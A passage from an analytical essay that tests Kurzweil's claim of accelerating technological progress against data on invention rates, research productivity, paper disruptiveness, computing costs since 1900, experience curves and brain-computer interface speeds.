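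The rate of important developments per person was highest in the decade around 1845. The modified bell curve that Huebner fitted to the yearly data from 1453 to 2003 peaks in 1873 and falls throughout the twentieth century. *Entering a dark age of innovation* (Adler, 2005) reports that the rate had dropped to seven important developments per billion people per year, the same as in 1600. Huebner compared technology to a tree and said that people have discovered most of the trunk and main branches, leaving the twigs and leaves. He estimated that technology had reached 85% of its economic limit, the point beyond which further inventions are possible but not worth their cost.

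Huebner's 85% figure depends heavily on his choice of curve. A bell curve has to fall back toward zero, so by fitting one he assumed that a limit exists. He then multiplied the curve by world population to get the number of innovations per year. The 85% is the share of all those innovations that falls before 2004, and the remaining 15% is a projection from the curve.

The peak in 1873 depends just as heavily on dividing by population. Huebner acknowledged that the twentieth century produced more innovations than the nineteenth, and that the rate per person fell because population grew faster. Multiplying his fitted curve by world population gives a total that roughly doubled, from a little over 20 events a year in 1873 to about 40 in 1980, then fell to about 36 in 2000. The rate per person is the right measure of whether inventing has become harder, but the amount of change people live through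 depends more on the total, because any number of people can use an invention once it exists.

Adler collected several replies. Kurzweil called the list of about 7,000 events arbitrary and said it had no basis as a measure of innovation, a complaint that applies at least as well to his own milestones. John Smart of the Acceleration Studies Foundation argued that innovation increasingly happens "under the hood", where historians don't see it, for instance in the computation used to design and build a car. Huebner answered that if the people who chronicle technology don't notice something, it is probably minor. That seems too dismissive, because many small improvements can add up to a large one even if none of them is listed. Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, wanted to track capabilities such as transport speed and the cost of computation instead, and observed that only some had followed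 exponential trends.

The chronicle may omit recent inventions that will later prove important, because historians can't yet tell which ones will matter. But it also includes minor recent improvements, such as 37 entries for space shuttle missions between 1981 and 2003, and Huebner argued that removing these would make the decline steeper. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* reports that Huebner's figures correlate at 0.865 with those in Charles Murray's *Human Accomplishment*, a separate inventory. That makes it less likely that the decline comes from one book's choice of entries, but as with the milestones, two authors can share a bias.

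Patent counts don't depend on a historian's judgement. Huebner also divided the patents granted to US residents by the US population, and that rate peaked in 1916. Reason (2005) reports that the rate had halved by 1985 and was back to 75% of its peak by 1999. The rebound need not mean that people had become more inventive. The Adam Smith Institute points out that patent law changed a good deal over the period, and ITIF notes that companies sometimes patent heavily for defensive reasons. A raw count also gives the microchip the same weight as a patent that nobody uses. Sanders (1962), in *Some Difficulties in Measuring Inventive Activity*, examined research inputs, the rate of technological progress and patent statistics, and found none of them satisfactory even as a crude measure of inventiveness.

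### More researchers for the same progress

Counting inventions leaves out how much work they took. In many economic models, long-run growth is the product of two terms:

$g = \alpha \times S$

Here $g$ is the percentage growth rate of whatever researchers are trying to improve, $S$ is the effective number of researchers, and $\alpha$ is research productivity. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) estimated $S$ and $\alpha$ for various industries, products and firms. They found that research effort was rising substantially while research productivity was falling sharply.

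Their best-known case is Moore's law. Doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) puts the corresponding fall in research productivity at about 6.8% a year. At that rate, productivity drops to an eighteenth of its starting level in just over forty years.

Chip density kept doubling anyway, because effort grew about as fast as productivity fell. If $\alpha$ falls to an eighteenth and $S$ rises eighteenfold, $g$ doesn't change. Steady exponential progress in chips therefore coincided with a long decline in the average researcher's productivity.

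These figures also give a rough value for $h$, the exponent introduced earlier that measures how quickly problems get harder. In that model, the rate of progress settles at the growth rate of resources divided by $h$. Density that doubles every two years grows at about 35% a year, and effort grew at about 6.8%, so $h$ is about 0.2. Kurzweil's equations set it at zero. If the number of researchers stopped growing, the percentage growth rate of chip density would halve in about fifteen years. Other fields could have a much higher or lower $h$.

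The decline also depends on measuring progress in percentages. Twenty-one doublings over 42 years multiply chip density about two million times. Even with 18 times as many researchers, the average researcher adds more than 100,000 times as many transistors to a chip each year as one in the early 1970s did. If we measured output in transistors, ideas would seem far more productive than before. Percentages are still better for testing Kurzweil's law, because it is a claim about exponential growth, but they don't show that today's researchers achieve less in any everyday sense.

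Economists still disagree about whether research is becoming less productive. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) lists three grounds for doubt: ideas may be getting cheaper to produce, the measurements may be flawed, or the pattern may come from technology becoming less disruptive rather than research becoming less efficient. It also identifies at least five measures of research productivity, which do not rise and fall together. If productivity has fallen, the paper's review of earlier work suggests several reasons: newcomers have to learn more before they can contribute as knowledge expands, the division of science into narrow disciplines makes it harder to combine ideas, and research has become more team-based and more averse to risk.

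### Are discoveries becoming less disruptive?

Researchers have also tried to measure whether new work changes the direction of a field. The usual tool is the CD index, which uses citations. If a paper makes earlier work obsolete, later authors should cite it without citing the papers it built on. If it extends earlier work, they should tend to cite both. The index is

$CD = \frac{n_F - n_B}{n_F + n_B + n_R}$

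where $n_F$ is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its references, $n_B$ the number that cite both, and $n_R$ the number that cite only the references. A score of 1 means fully disruptive and −1 fully consolidating. If six later works cite only the paper, two cite both and two cite only its references, it scores 0.4.

Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith found in 2017 that the CD index had declined across 2.9 million US patents from 1977 to 2005, according to the research inventory *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026). In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Funk extended the analysis to 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents published since the Second World War. Skeptic's *The Waning of Scientific Innovation* summarizes the result as a drop in innovation of at least 90%. This is an overstatement because the drop is in the average CD score, which can fall when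 citation practices change even if the research itself doesn't.

Critics soon identified a possible artefact. If a database records no references for a paper, it can't show later works citing those references, so the paper gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. Such records may be common among older papers simply because the data are incomplete. Suppose every paper with recorded references scores 0, and the share of papers without them falls from 30% to 3%. The average score then falls from 0.30 to 0.03, a 90% decline, although no paper with recorded references has become less disruptive.

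*Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) tests this objection with a regression that controls for whether a paper or patent cites nothing. The critics were right that this matters a great deal, since papers that cite nothing score 0.69 higher than other papers, and patents that cite nothing score 0.54 higher than other patents. After the adjustment, papers' scores still fall by 0.013 points between the mid-1940s and 1969, which is statistically clear but small on a scale from −1 to 1. The adjustment also can't remove every change in citation habits. As reference lists get longer, later authors become more likely to cite both a paper and something it cited, which lowers the paper's score.

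Even if the fall in average disruptiveness is real, it doesn't show that breakthroughs are becoming rarer. Park, Leahey and Funk found that the number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed nearly constant while the total number published grew enormously, so the growth in less disruptive work lowered the average. Breakthroughs are therefore arriving about as often as before, though each takes more research than it used to.

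## Is progress in information technology speeding up?

Computing gives a clearer test of acceleration than lists of inventions, because records of the speed and price of individual machines go back more than a century. It also provides Kurzweil's best evidence that growth rates themselves rise. If he is right, doubling times should have shortened fairly steadily during the twentieth century and kept shortening since he published his chart in 2001.

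### The chart of 49 machines

Kurzweil plotted the speed that a thousand inflation-adjusted dollars bought in 49 well-known calculators and computers, using a logarithmic scale. Steady exponential growth would have made a straight line, but his points curved upward. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. He noted that it took ninety years to get the first million instructions per second for a thousand dollars, while by 2001 the industry was adding that much every day. Steady exponential growth would produce a similar contrast, so his case for acceleration depends on the shrinking doubling times.

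The chart measures something different from Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on the most cost-effective chip would double every year. In 1975 he changed this to every two years, lengthening the doubling time within the law's first decade. He never gave the often-quoted figure of 18 months, as the investor Steve Jurvetson points out in *The Moore's Law Update for 128 Years* (2024). Jurvetson prefers Kurzweil's measure because customers pay for computing and storage rather than transistors. That measure also allows comparisons with machines built before chips existed.

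### One break or a steady acceleration?

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, by the economist William Nordhaus (2007), compares 253 devices with a person using pencil and paper. One unit of computing power is roughly the ability to add two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds and multiply two in 80 seconds. By 2006, computing had improved on this by a factor of between 1.7 trillion, measured by raw speed, and 76 trillion, measured by cost relative to wages. The second figure is larger because wages rose while computing got cheaper.

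No single test suits every machine over such a long period, so Nordhaus used addition times for mechanical calculators and suites of demanding programs for modern computers, then linked the results into one index. Errors can accumulate when results are linked, so to check the index he had an ordinary PC do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. By this test the PC was 470 billion times as powerful as a person, close to the index's figure of 410 billion.

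Nearly all the improvement came after the Second World War. Nordhaus estimates that the mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s were perhaps ten times as capable as a skilled clerk. He tested for a break in the trend and found that the most likely year was 1944, although he couldn't clearly distinguish it from the years on either side.

To compare this with Kurzweil's account, we can use the formula in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* that he matched to twentieth-century data:

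$\log_{10} S = 6 \times 3.4^{(Y-1900)/100} - 11$

Here $S$ is the number of calculations per second that a thousand dollars buys in year $Y$. Because $\log_{10} S$ rises by more each year than it did the year before, the doubling time shrinks. The table gives the average time, in years, for computing per dollar to double, calculated from the formula and from Nordhaus's estimated rates of price decline.

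| Period | Kurzweil's formula | Nordhaus's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 3.1 (from 1900) | no statistically clear improvement |
| 1945–1955 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 1955–1965 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 1965–1975 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 1975–1985 | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| 1985–1995 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 1995–2006 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

The formula's doubling time gets shorter in every period. In Nordhaus's estimates, the doubling time got longer for decades after the war, then dropped sharply after 1985. He found highly significant accelerations starting in 1945 and 1985, and left open the cause of the slowdown in the 1960s and 1970s. The 1985 acceleration came without a new paradigm. The industry was still improving microprocessors descended from a 1971 Intel chip, using a basic computer design from 1946. This doesn't fit Kurzweil's picture, in which each new paradigm speeds up progress when the last one runs out, though he could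 call it the steep part of one paradigm's S-curve.

Much the same history can look like a smooth acceleration to one person and a sudden break to another. Suppose Kurzweil's formula for smooth acceleration were exactly right, and we had data for one machine per decade from 1900 to 2000. On a logarithmic scale, the best-fitting pair of straight lines that meet in 1950 would account for 99.8% of the variation in those eleven points. No point would be off the lines by more than a factor of 2.5, and the lines would imply a doubling time of 3.1 years before 1950 and 1.6 years after. Errors that small would be hidden by the noise in real data, since published estimates of early machines' performance differ by up to a factor of three. The choice between the two descriptions matters mainly for forecasting, because the straight line continues at a doubling time of 1.6 years while the curve keeps getting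 steeper.

Evidence from before the Second World War should help to decide between Kurzweil and Nordhaus. Kurzweil estimated that computing per dollar was already doubling every three years or so, while Nordhaus found little improvement. But the data from this period are the worst. Nordhaus had figures for 32 technologies from before 1940 and considered 12 of them reasonably reliable. The two also calculated cost differently. Kurzweil divided a machine's speed by its price, while Nordhaus spread the price over the machine's use and added operating costs.

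AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compares several datasets and lends some support to the break. In the dataset that Muehlhauser and Rieber extended, computing per dollar rose tenfold about every twenty years before the 1940s and about every five years afterwards. But that dataset and Nordhaus's both draw heavily on figures collected by Hans Moravec, so this isn't independent confirmation.

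### Six records of storage, bandwidth and computation

Nagy and colleagues ran a more formal test on six data series covering information storage, bandwidth and computing speed, each measured both as a technical capability and per dollar. Five of the series go back to the nineteenth century. They include a machine only if it beat every earlier one, so they track the best technology available at each date.

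The test uses a flexible family of curves:

$y(t) = \left(1 + \lambda(\alpha + \beta t)\right)^{1/\lambda}$

Here $y$ is performance, $t$ is time, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data, and $\lambda$ sets the shape of the curve. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the curve becomes an ordinary exponential. If $\lambda$ is negative, growth is superexponential and the doubling time shrinks by about $0.69\,|\lambda|$ years each year. With $\lambda = -0.02$, for example, it shrinks by 1.4 years over a century. Eventually the doubling time reaches zero and performance becomes infinite.

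For all six records, $\lambda$ was negative and statistically significant, so the researchers rejected simple exponential growth. They also estimated when each curve would reach infinity, but the margins of error were too wide for the dates to be meaningful.

Nagy and colleagues then tried two other shapes, a pair of exponentials joined at a break, as in Nordhaus's account, and Kurzweil's double exponential. They compared the curves using a score that rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. The broken exponential beat the $\lambda$ curve on five of the six records, and the double exponential lost to it on four, but they considered the differences too small to establish a ranking. They didn't treat the breaks they found as technological revolutions, and they suspected that the broken exponential would predict badly, because if there can be a second trend, there can also be a third.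 They didn't rule out that the double exponential might forecast best.

People who believe in accelerating change often find the rejection of simple exponential growth useful, but it shows only that improvement was faster late in these records than early on, which Kurzweil and Nordhaus both accept. A single jump in the 1940s could produce that result. More recent data is needed to tell whether doubling times were still shrinking at the end of the century and whether they have shrunk since.

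### Ordinary processors after 2004

For decades, shrinking a transistor also reduced the power it needed, so manufacturers could fit twice as many on a chip without making it draw more electricity. This relationship, called Dennard scaling, ended around 2004. After that, higher clock speeds would have produced too much heat, and clock speeds stalled. Kurzweil's 2005 book had used a 2002 industry forecast to project rising speeds through 2016, but Muehlhauser and Rieber report that actual speeds fell substantially short. Instead of raising clock speeds, manufacturers put several processor cores on each chip. Extra cores help a lot with work that can be divided up, but much less with a task whose steps must be done in order.

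Progress in some kinds of memory has slowed too. For about twenty years, each new generation of DRAM, a computer's main working memory, held four times as much as the one three years earlier, so capacity doubled every eighteen months. After 1998 the doubling time rose to two years, and between 2006 and 2010 capacity doubled only once. The price of hard-disk storage fell exponentially for about thirty years until floods in Thailand destroyed factories in 2011. Prices then rose for a while and were still comparatively flat when Muehlhauser and Rieber wrote about them in 2014.

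*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extended Nordhaus's approach to recent processors by matching scores on standard test programs with chips' launch prices. On average across four tests, the cost of a given amount of computing halved about every 1.5 years between 2000 and 2005, every 3.4 years between 2005 and 2015, and every 21 years between 2015 and 2022.

The last figure overstates the slowdown for most purposes. On the two tests of throughput, which count how many tasks a machine completes in a given time, costs still halved every six or seven years after 2015. On one test of single-task speed, costs rose. Without that test, the average halving time is about eight years. The pandemic and the resulting chip shortages may also have kept prices up, although the slowdown began earlier. Because companies mainly use these tests for high-end servers, the results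 may not apply to phones or home computers.

Performance has also fallen behind Moore's law. According to Nordhaus, computing power grew 18% a year faster than the law implied between 1982 and 2001, helped by better design as well as denser chips. Coyle and Hampton found that it grew more slowly than the law implied in every period they examined between 1998 and 2023.

Kurzweil would expect a new technology to take over as an old one levels off, and to some extent graphics processing units, or GPUs, did so. These chips were designed to draw images by doing many calculations at once, which also suits machine learning. The cost of GPU computing halved about every 2.1 years between 2006 and 2015 and about every 3.7 years from then until 2022. GPUs improved much faster than ordinary processors did in the same years, but more slowly than ordinary processors had in the early 2000s. GPUs are also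 integrated circuits, so they still belong to the fifth paradigm on Kurzweil's list.

Coyle and Hampton had no data on how much of the world's computing takes place on GPUs, so they tried several assumptions. Under all of them, computing got cheaper much more slowly after 2015 than between 2000 and 2005. The combined cost of computing halved only every 16 years after 2015 if the GPU share reached 5% by 2022, and every four to five years if the share grew to about half. They date the overall slowdown to the mid-2010s, although their figures for ordinary processors also show one after 2005.

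### What the formula predicted for today

Kurzweil's formula gives a doubling time of 1.2 years in 2000, 0.91 years in 2023 and 0.88 years in 2026. It implies that a thousand dollars should have bought about $10^{16}$ calculations per second in 2023, and should buy about $1.1 \times 10^{17}$ in 2026. The LessWrong post *Super-exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* (2023), which defends the superexponential trend, lists four chips that offered between $5 \times 10^{13}$ and $1.3 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second for a thousand dollars. Even the best of these fell short of the formula's 2023 prediction by a factor of about 80. It fell short of Kurzweil's 2001 estimate for about the same year, $2 \times 10^{16}$, by a factor of about 150.

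This comparison favors Kurzweil because the figure for the best chip on the list, Nvidia's H100, counts 8-bit operations, a low-precision form of arithmetic that works well for AI. A cheap gaming chip that performed about $8 \times 10^{13}$ operations at the higher 32-bit precision fell short by a factor of more than 130.

Computing per dollar still grew about 50,000-fold from the level that Kurzweil's formula gives for 2000 to the best chip of 2023, or a doubling every year and a half. That is close to the sixteen-month doubling time in his 2024 book. But his formula required doubling times to fall below a year, and instead they got longer.

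Prices since then make it unlikely that the gap has closed. *AI chip production*, a dataset from the research institute Epoch AI, expresses chips' computing power as a number of H100s. It estimates that one H100's worth of computing power cost about $38,000 with the A100, Nvidia's previous leading chip, $25,000 with the H100 itself, and about $4,400 with the TPU v6e, a Google chip that became available in 2024. The TPU figure is an estimate of what the chip cost, since Google doesn't sell its TPUs at retail. For Kurzweil's formula to hold in 2026, the same computing power would have to cost about $36, even on the most generous count of the H100's speed, which would require the price to have fallen by a factor of 120 in about two years.

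An updated version of Kurzweil's chart can nevertheless give the impression that the trend has held. Jurvetson's version covers 128 years and a $10^{21}$-fold improvement in computing per dollar. Each mark on its vertical axis represents a factor of 100, so a shortfall by a factor of 80 is smaller than the gap between two marks. His chart also follows whichever type of chip is in the lead, moving from Intel's processors to Nvidia's GPUs and then to chips designed only for AI. This is a reasonable way to measure what money can buy, but specialized chips reach their top speeds only on certain kinds of arithmetic, so the chart overstates the gains for other work. Jurvetson also presents the trend as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, with an average doubling time of about 1.8 years. If it continues for another twenty years, as he recommends assuming, growth would be exponential, but doubling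 times would not shorten further.

The LessWrong post argues instead that estimates of two or three years per doubling cover only the GPU era, and that a new paradigm could return computing to the steeper curve. In that case, price-performance might improve a thousandfold between 2023 and 2030 instead of tenfold. One commenter objected that transistors are approaching the size of atoms and that erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. The author replied that better manufacturing can make computing cheaper even if chips don't get faster. That is true, but the savings would have to be enormous and come faster every year.

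The post also claims that at any time in the previous hundred years, a forecast of exponential growth for the next decade would have been too low. Nordhaus's estimates contradict this. A forecaster in 1955 who extended the growth rate of the previous ten years would have predicted about 30 times the actual computing per dollar in 1985. Assuming accelerating growth would have made the error larger.

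### Cheaper AI output

Some of the other factors that determine the cost of using AI have improved much faster than hardware. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that better training methods and data make models about three times cheaper to develop each year, which halves the cost about every seven and a half months. Epoch AI has also estimated that the cost of running a language model at a given level of performance falls 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level.

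Even the slowest of these declines halves the cost in less than four months, far faster than Kurzweil's formula predicts for hardware. The acceleration may have moved from chips to software, but these figures can't establish that. They cover only a few years and don't show that the rate of decline has increased. The annual rate also varies by a factor of 100 depending on the performance level chosen, which makes it easy to pick a favourable trend. The total cost of answering a question may not fall as fast either, because models' responses to benchmark questions are getting longer, according to Epoch AI.

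### More computing is a different thing from cheaper computing

The amount of computing that companies buy can grow because chips improve or because companies spend more. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 57,000 H100-class chips in the first quarter of 2023 and about 422,000 in the fourth, at a constant price of $25,000 each. Quarterly sales rose more than sevenfold, while price-performance didn't change.

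The largest AI supercomputers show the same difference over a longer period. Their computing performance doubled every nine months, but the cost of acquiring them doubled every thirteen months, so performance per dollar doubled only about every 2.4 years. The computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, but much of this growth came from developers using more chips.

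New computing capacity is still growing very fast, but more slowly than in 2023. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. At 2.5-fold a year, additions double about every nine months. The 2023 surge followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Nvidia's H100 chip led it. Some signs suggest that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before sales of Nvidia's next generation of chips, called Rubin.

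Counting operations per second can also miss improvements that matter for a particular use. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks, grew 4.6-fold in one year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Memory is one reason the two can differ. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX InferenceXv3* explains that agents' long conversations put heavy demands on memory, so a chip that moves data more efficiently can serve more agents without doing more arithmetic. Measured by the capacity to run agents, recent progress is faster than the operation counts suggest, but a single year of growth can't show whether it is speeding up.

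## Does the rest of technology follow the pattern of computing?

Kurzweil expects other technologies to improve the way computing has, once they become information technologies. Whether that is plausible depends partly on how unusual computing is. Researchers have studied this by comparing how quickly the inflation-adjusted costs of different products have fallen.

### Many exponentials, few of them fast

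In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) gathered cost and production records spanning 10 to 39 years for each of 62 technologies, including beer, aluminium and transistors. They used every series that met a few basic conditions, so the sample is fairer than a set of hand-picked success stories. They concluded that information technologies are "not special" in the form of their improvement. Costs also fall roughly exponentially in many other industries, but more slowly.

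Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, drew mostly on the same database, so their results aren't independent confirmation. Of their 66 technologies, 13, including corn, crude oil and nuclear electricity, showed no statistically significant improvement. The table converts some of their estimates into yearly percentages.

| Technology | Average yearly change in unit cost | Time for cost to halve |
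|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | −57% | 10 months |
| Hard disks | −44% | 1.2 years |
| Transistors | −39% | 1.4 years |
| DRAM | −36% | 1.5 years |
| Laser diodes | −30% | 1.9 years |
| Polyester fibre | −11% | 6 years |
| Solar modules | −10% | 7 years |
| Cars (US) | −8% | 9 years |
| Milk (US) | −2% | 35 years |
| Nuclear electricity | +14% | – |

The first five rows list the only technologies in the dataset whose costs fell by more than about 11% a year. Four are electronic hardware and the fifth is DNA sequencing. The median decline among the 53 improving technologies is about 7% a year, which halves the cost in a decade. Computing has therefore followed the same pattern of progress as a typical technology, but much faster.

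Another group of researchers estimated improvement rates for 1,757 areas of technology from the way patents cite one another. According to MIT News, more than 80% of technologies improve by less than 25% a year, and the fast ones are concentrated in a few fields. These rates are predicted from patent data, not measured directly, but they cover far more technologies than the cost records do.

Unit costs also leave out changes in quality. A television set today does much more than one from 1950, but the price per set doesn't reflect that. A record of twenty years is also too short to reveal a growth rate that changes slowly. Farmer and Lafond note that long records of computing look superexponential, so steady exponential improvement may be a good approximation only for periods of up to about fifty years.

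Their model of cost also differs from the smooth curves on Kurzweil's charts:

$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$

Here $y_t$ is the logarithm of the cost in year $t$, $\mu$ is the average yearly change and $n_t$ is a random shock. Shocks accumulate, so after a bad year the model forecasts from the new, higher cost and does not assume a return to the old trend line. Farmer and Lafond found that this model forecasts better on average than a fixed trend line, so a technology's past trend is no reason to expect it to catch up after falling behind.

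### Wright's law

So far, time has been the only explanation for falling costs. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed that experience drives them down instead. In its modern form, Wright's law holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, doubles:

$c = B\,x^{-w}$

where $c$ is the cost of a unit, $x$ is cumulative production, and $B$ and $w$ are constants. Our World in Data (2024) puts the fall for solar panels at about 20% per doubling. For lithium-ion batteries, Energy Explained's *Batteries and Learning Curves* gives about 18% since 2000.

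Wright's law can produce the same curves as exponential improvement over time. Suppose cost falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative production. Cost then falls 20% a year in an industry where doubling takes one year, and 4.4% a year where it takes five. Both industries' costs would follow a straight line on a logarithmic chart, and someone who looked only at dates might conclude that one technology inherently improves faster.

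Devendra Sahal pointed out this equivalence decades ago, and Nagy and colleagues confirmed it in their data. Cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every industry, so Wright's law forecast costs only slightly better than a plain exponential trend. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports a similarly small advantage and that when one method makes a large error, the other usually errs in the same direction.

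The two explanations make different predictions when production stops growing exponentially. Suppose an industry has made 100 units and now makes 10 a year. Its next doubling takes ten years, the one after that twenty, and the next forty. Under Wright's law, cost then falls by a smaller percentage each year, even if engineers keep learning from every unit. Growth does slow as markets fill up. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (2026) covers 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, whose growth followed S-curves. Wright's law gives Kurzweil's argument a feedback loop, since cheaper products sell more and higher sales make them cheaper, but the loop weakens as demand runs out.

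Production may cause costs to fall, or low costs may simply attract buyers. The Second World War helps distinguish between these explanations, because governments bought weapons whether or not prices had fallen. Our World in Data describes research finding that prices fell faster as wartime production rose, then went back to a slower decline when demand shrank. This is good evidence that experience lowers costs, though it doesn't show that experience is the only cause. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright studied cheaper manufacture of a fixed design. Much of the progress in computing, however, came from new designs.

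Experience doesn't always lower costs, either. Nuclear power became more expensive in the United States as utilities built more of it, although evidence from South Korea in *The structure of technological learning* (2026) suggests that a country can learn to build reactors more cheaply. Our World in Data says that most technologies, including bicycles and fridges, don't follow Wright's law. That seems to conflict with Nagy and colleagues, but part of the disagreement is about how fast costs must fall to count. The cost of electric cookers in Farmer and Lafond's data fell by 2% a year, a decline that is detectable over two decades but that few shoppers would notice.

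Solar cells and batteries are the best examples of rapid progress outside computing. A watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956, in 2013 dollars, and 82 cents in 2013. Our World in Data reported in 2024 that the cost of solar power had fallen 90% in a decade, and the cost of batteries more than 90%. Over the long run, the cost of solar panels has fallen 20% with each doubling of cumulative production. At that rate, a 90% fall would take about ten doublings, or a thousandfold increase, and solar capacity grew far less than that in a decade. Either panel costs fell faster than the long-run rate, or the 90% includes savings on things other than panels.

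Experts failed to foresee this. *Are we too pessimistic?* (Vatankhah Ghadim et al.) reviewed 40 studies and found that their cost projections for solar power and batteries were too high. About half of the projections for 2050 already match today's prices, according to pv magazine. Forecasts of US nuclear power costs, by contrast, were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Experts would probably have done better in both cases by extending the past trend. This supports Kurzweil's complaint that they underrate exponential change, but the trend for nuclear power was one of rising costs.

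### Aircraft stopped getting faster

Air speed was one of Lienhard's examples of steady exponential improvement, but that improvement didn't last. The Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, cruised at close to 600 miles an hour, and airliners still fly at about that speed. Concorde flew at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but no supersonic airliner replaced it.

The record for crewed jets levelled off too. A Lockheed SR-71 reached 2,193 miles an hour in 1976, and no crewed jet had beaten it by 2025. If the record had kept rising at the rate Lienhard found, tenfold every thirty years, it would have passed 90,000 miles an hour by then, several times the speed needed to escape the Earth's gravity. Rockets can go much faster than jets, but drag, noise and fuel costs have kept them from becoming the next paradigm for passenger travel.

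Airliners kept improving on other measures, such as safety and fuel efficiency. Modest, steady improvement can also matter a great deal. The power delivered by a dollar's worth of piston engine grew about 7% a year from 1896 to 1971, according to *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (2017). That is slow compared with computing, but it adds up to a roughly 200-fold gain over the period in which cars spread through the rich world.

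### The complexity brake

Some problems may get harder as researchers learn more about them. Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made this argument against Kurzweil in 2011, calling the effect the "complexity brake". Their main example was the brain. They wrote that a computer contains billions of identical transistors, while evolution has shaped each structure in the brain for a particular job, and scientists find more variation the closer they look. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes them as saying that "the more we learn, the more we realize there is to know". They expected the effect to end eventually, because the brain is finite, but not soon enough for Kurzweil's timetable.

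The brake is the same idea as the exponent $h$ in the earlier feedback model. Computer chips kept improving exponentially despite a brake of this kind, so its existence doesn't settle the dispute. The answer depends on the brake's strength, which Allen and Greaves didn't estimate. AI Impacts similarly criticizes their argument as too qualitative to show that progress will fall short by a particular date.

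Even exponentially improving tools can produce slow progress if each advance is much harder than the last. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) gives a hypothetical example of a technology in which each 1% improvement is ten times harder than the one before. If computers become ten times as powerful every five years, the technology improves by only 1% in the same period. The post's real example was speech recognition, where accuracy seemed to have reached diminishing returns. But within a few years neural networks cut error rates sharply, and in 2016 Microsoft researchers reported matching professional transcribers on recorded phone conversations. The old method had stalled, but the problem was easier than it had looked, much as Kurzweil's account of paradigms would suggest.

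Part of Kurzweil's 2011 reply to Allen was that the genome is too small to hold a separate design for every circuit in the brain. He had used the same kind of argument in his 2006 response to Kevin Kelly, where he estimated that the brain's design takes up only 30 to 100 million bytes of genetic information. This is a good argument against the claim that evolution designed each circuit separately. It is much weaker evidence about how hard the brain is to understand, because a short set of instructions can produce behaviour that is very difficult to predict. An adult brain also contains what it has learned, which isn't in the genome.

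Kurzweil also said that Allen had misread his plan. Overcoming Bias' *Kurzweil Rejects Ems* quotes him as denying that he wanted to simulate a whole brain without understanding it. He wanted researchers to work out how types of neurons function and how larger modules connect, then use the results to design AI. But this plan needs the kind of understanding that Allen and Greaves expected to come slowly. When an earlier critic wrote that better brain scans had not yet brought "vastly increased knowledge about the human brain", Kurzweil answered by citing a yearly doubling. Such a doubling would be easy to measure in scanning data but not in understanding, which has no unit of measurement.

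Allen and Greaves thought that building intelligence from scratch would also be slow. Since then, researchers have made rapid progress by training large neural networks on text and other data, without a detailed theory of the brain. The brake may well be real in neuroscience, but it held back AI far less than Allen and Greaves expected.

### From two bits a minute to speech

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann objected to a different step, applying a growth rate from computing elsewhere. In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), he used the example of interfaces that let people control a computer with brain signals. Users could send 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits a minute, or about five letters, by 2006. Enthusiasts said that if this continued, brain communication would be as fast as speech by 2020.

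The forecast doesn't follow from extending the two figures at either a constant ratio or a constant increment. Conversation runs at roughly 160 words a minute, or about 6,400 bits a minute at Nordmann's rate of eight bits a letter. If the rate had kept rising twentyfold every four years, it would have reached that speed around 2013. If it had risen by 38 bits a minute every four years, it would have been only about 22 letters a minute in 2020. Two data points aren't enough to tell which kind of growth is under way, let alone when it will stop.

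Actual progress fell between the two. It was fast, but the enthusiasts were wrong about 2020. In 2021 Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford reported that a paralysed man had typed 90 characters a minute by imagining writing by hand. In 2023 they reported 62 words a minute from a woman who was trying to speak, although the system got about a quarter of the words wrong. In 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis reported about 97% accuracy at roughly 32 words a minute. The 2023 speed is about 60 times the 2006 figure, a doubling every three years or so.

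Nordmann thought the main obstacle was the concentration needed to send each bit. Researchers have partly got around this by putting electrodes in the brain and decoding the signals for attempted hand or mouth movements, so users don't have to pick out letters one by one. He was right, though, that reading thoughts directly would require much more knowledge of how thoughts relate to brain activity.

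### Is medicine becoming an information technology?

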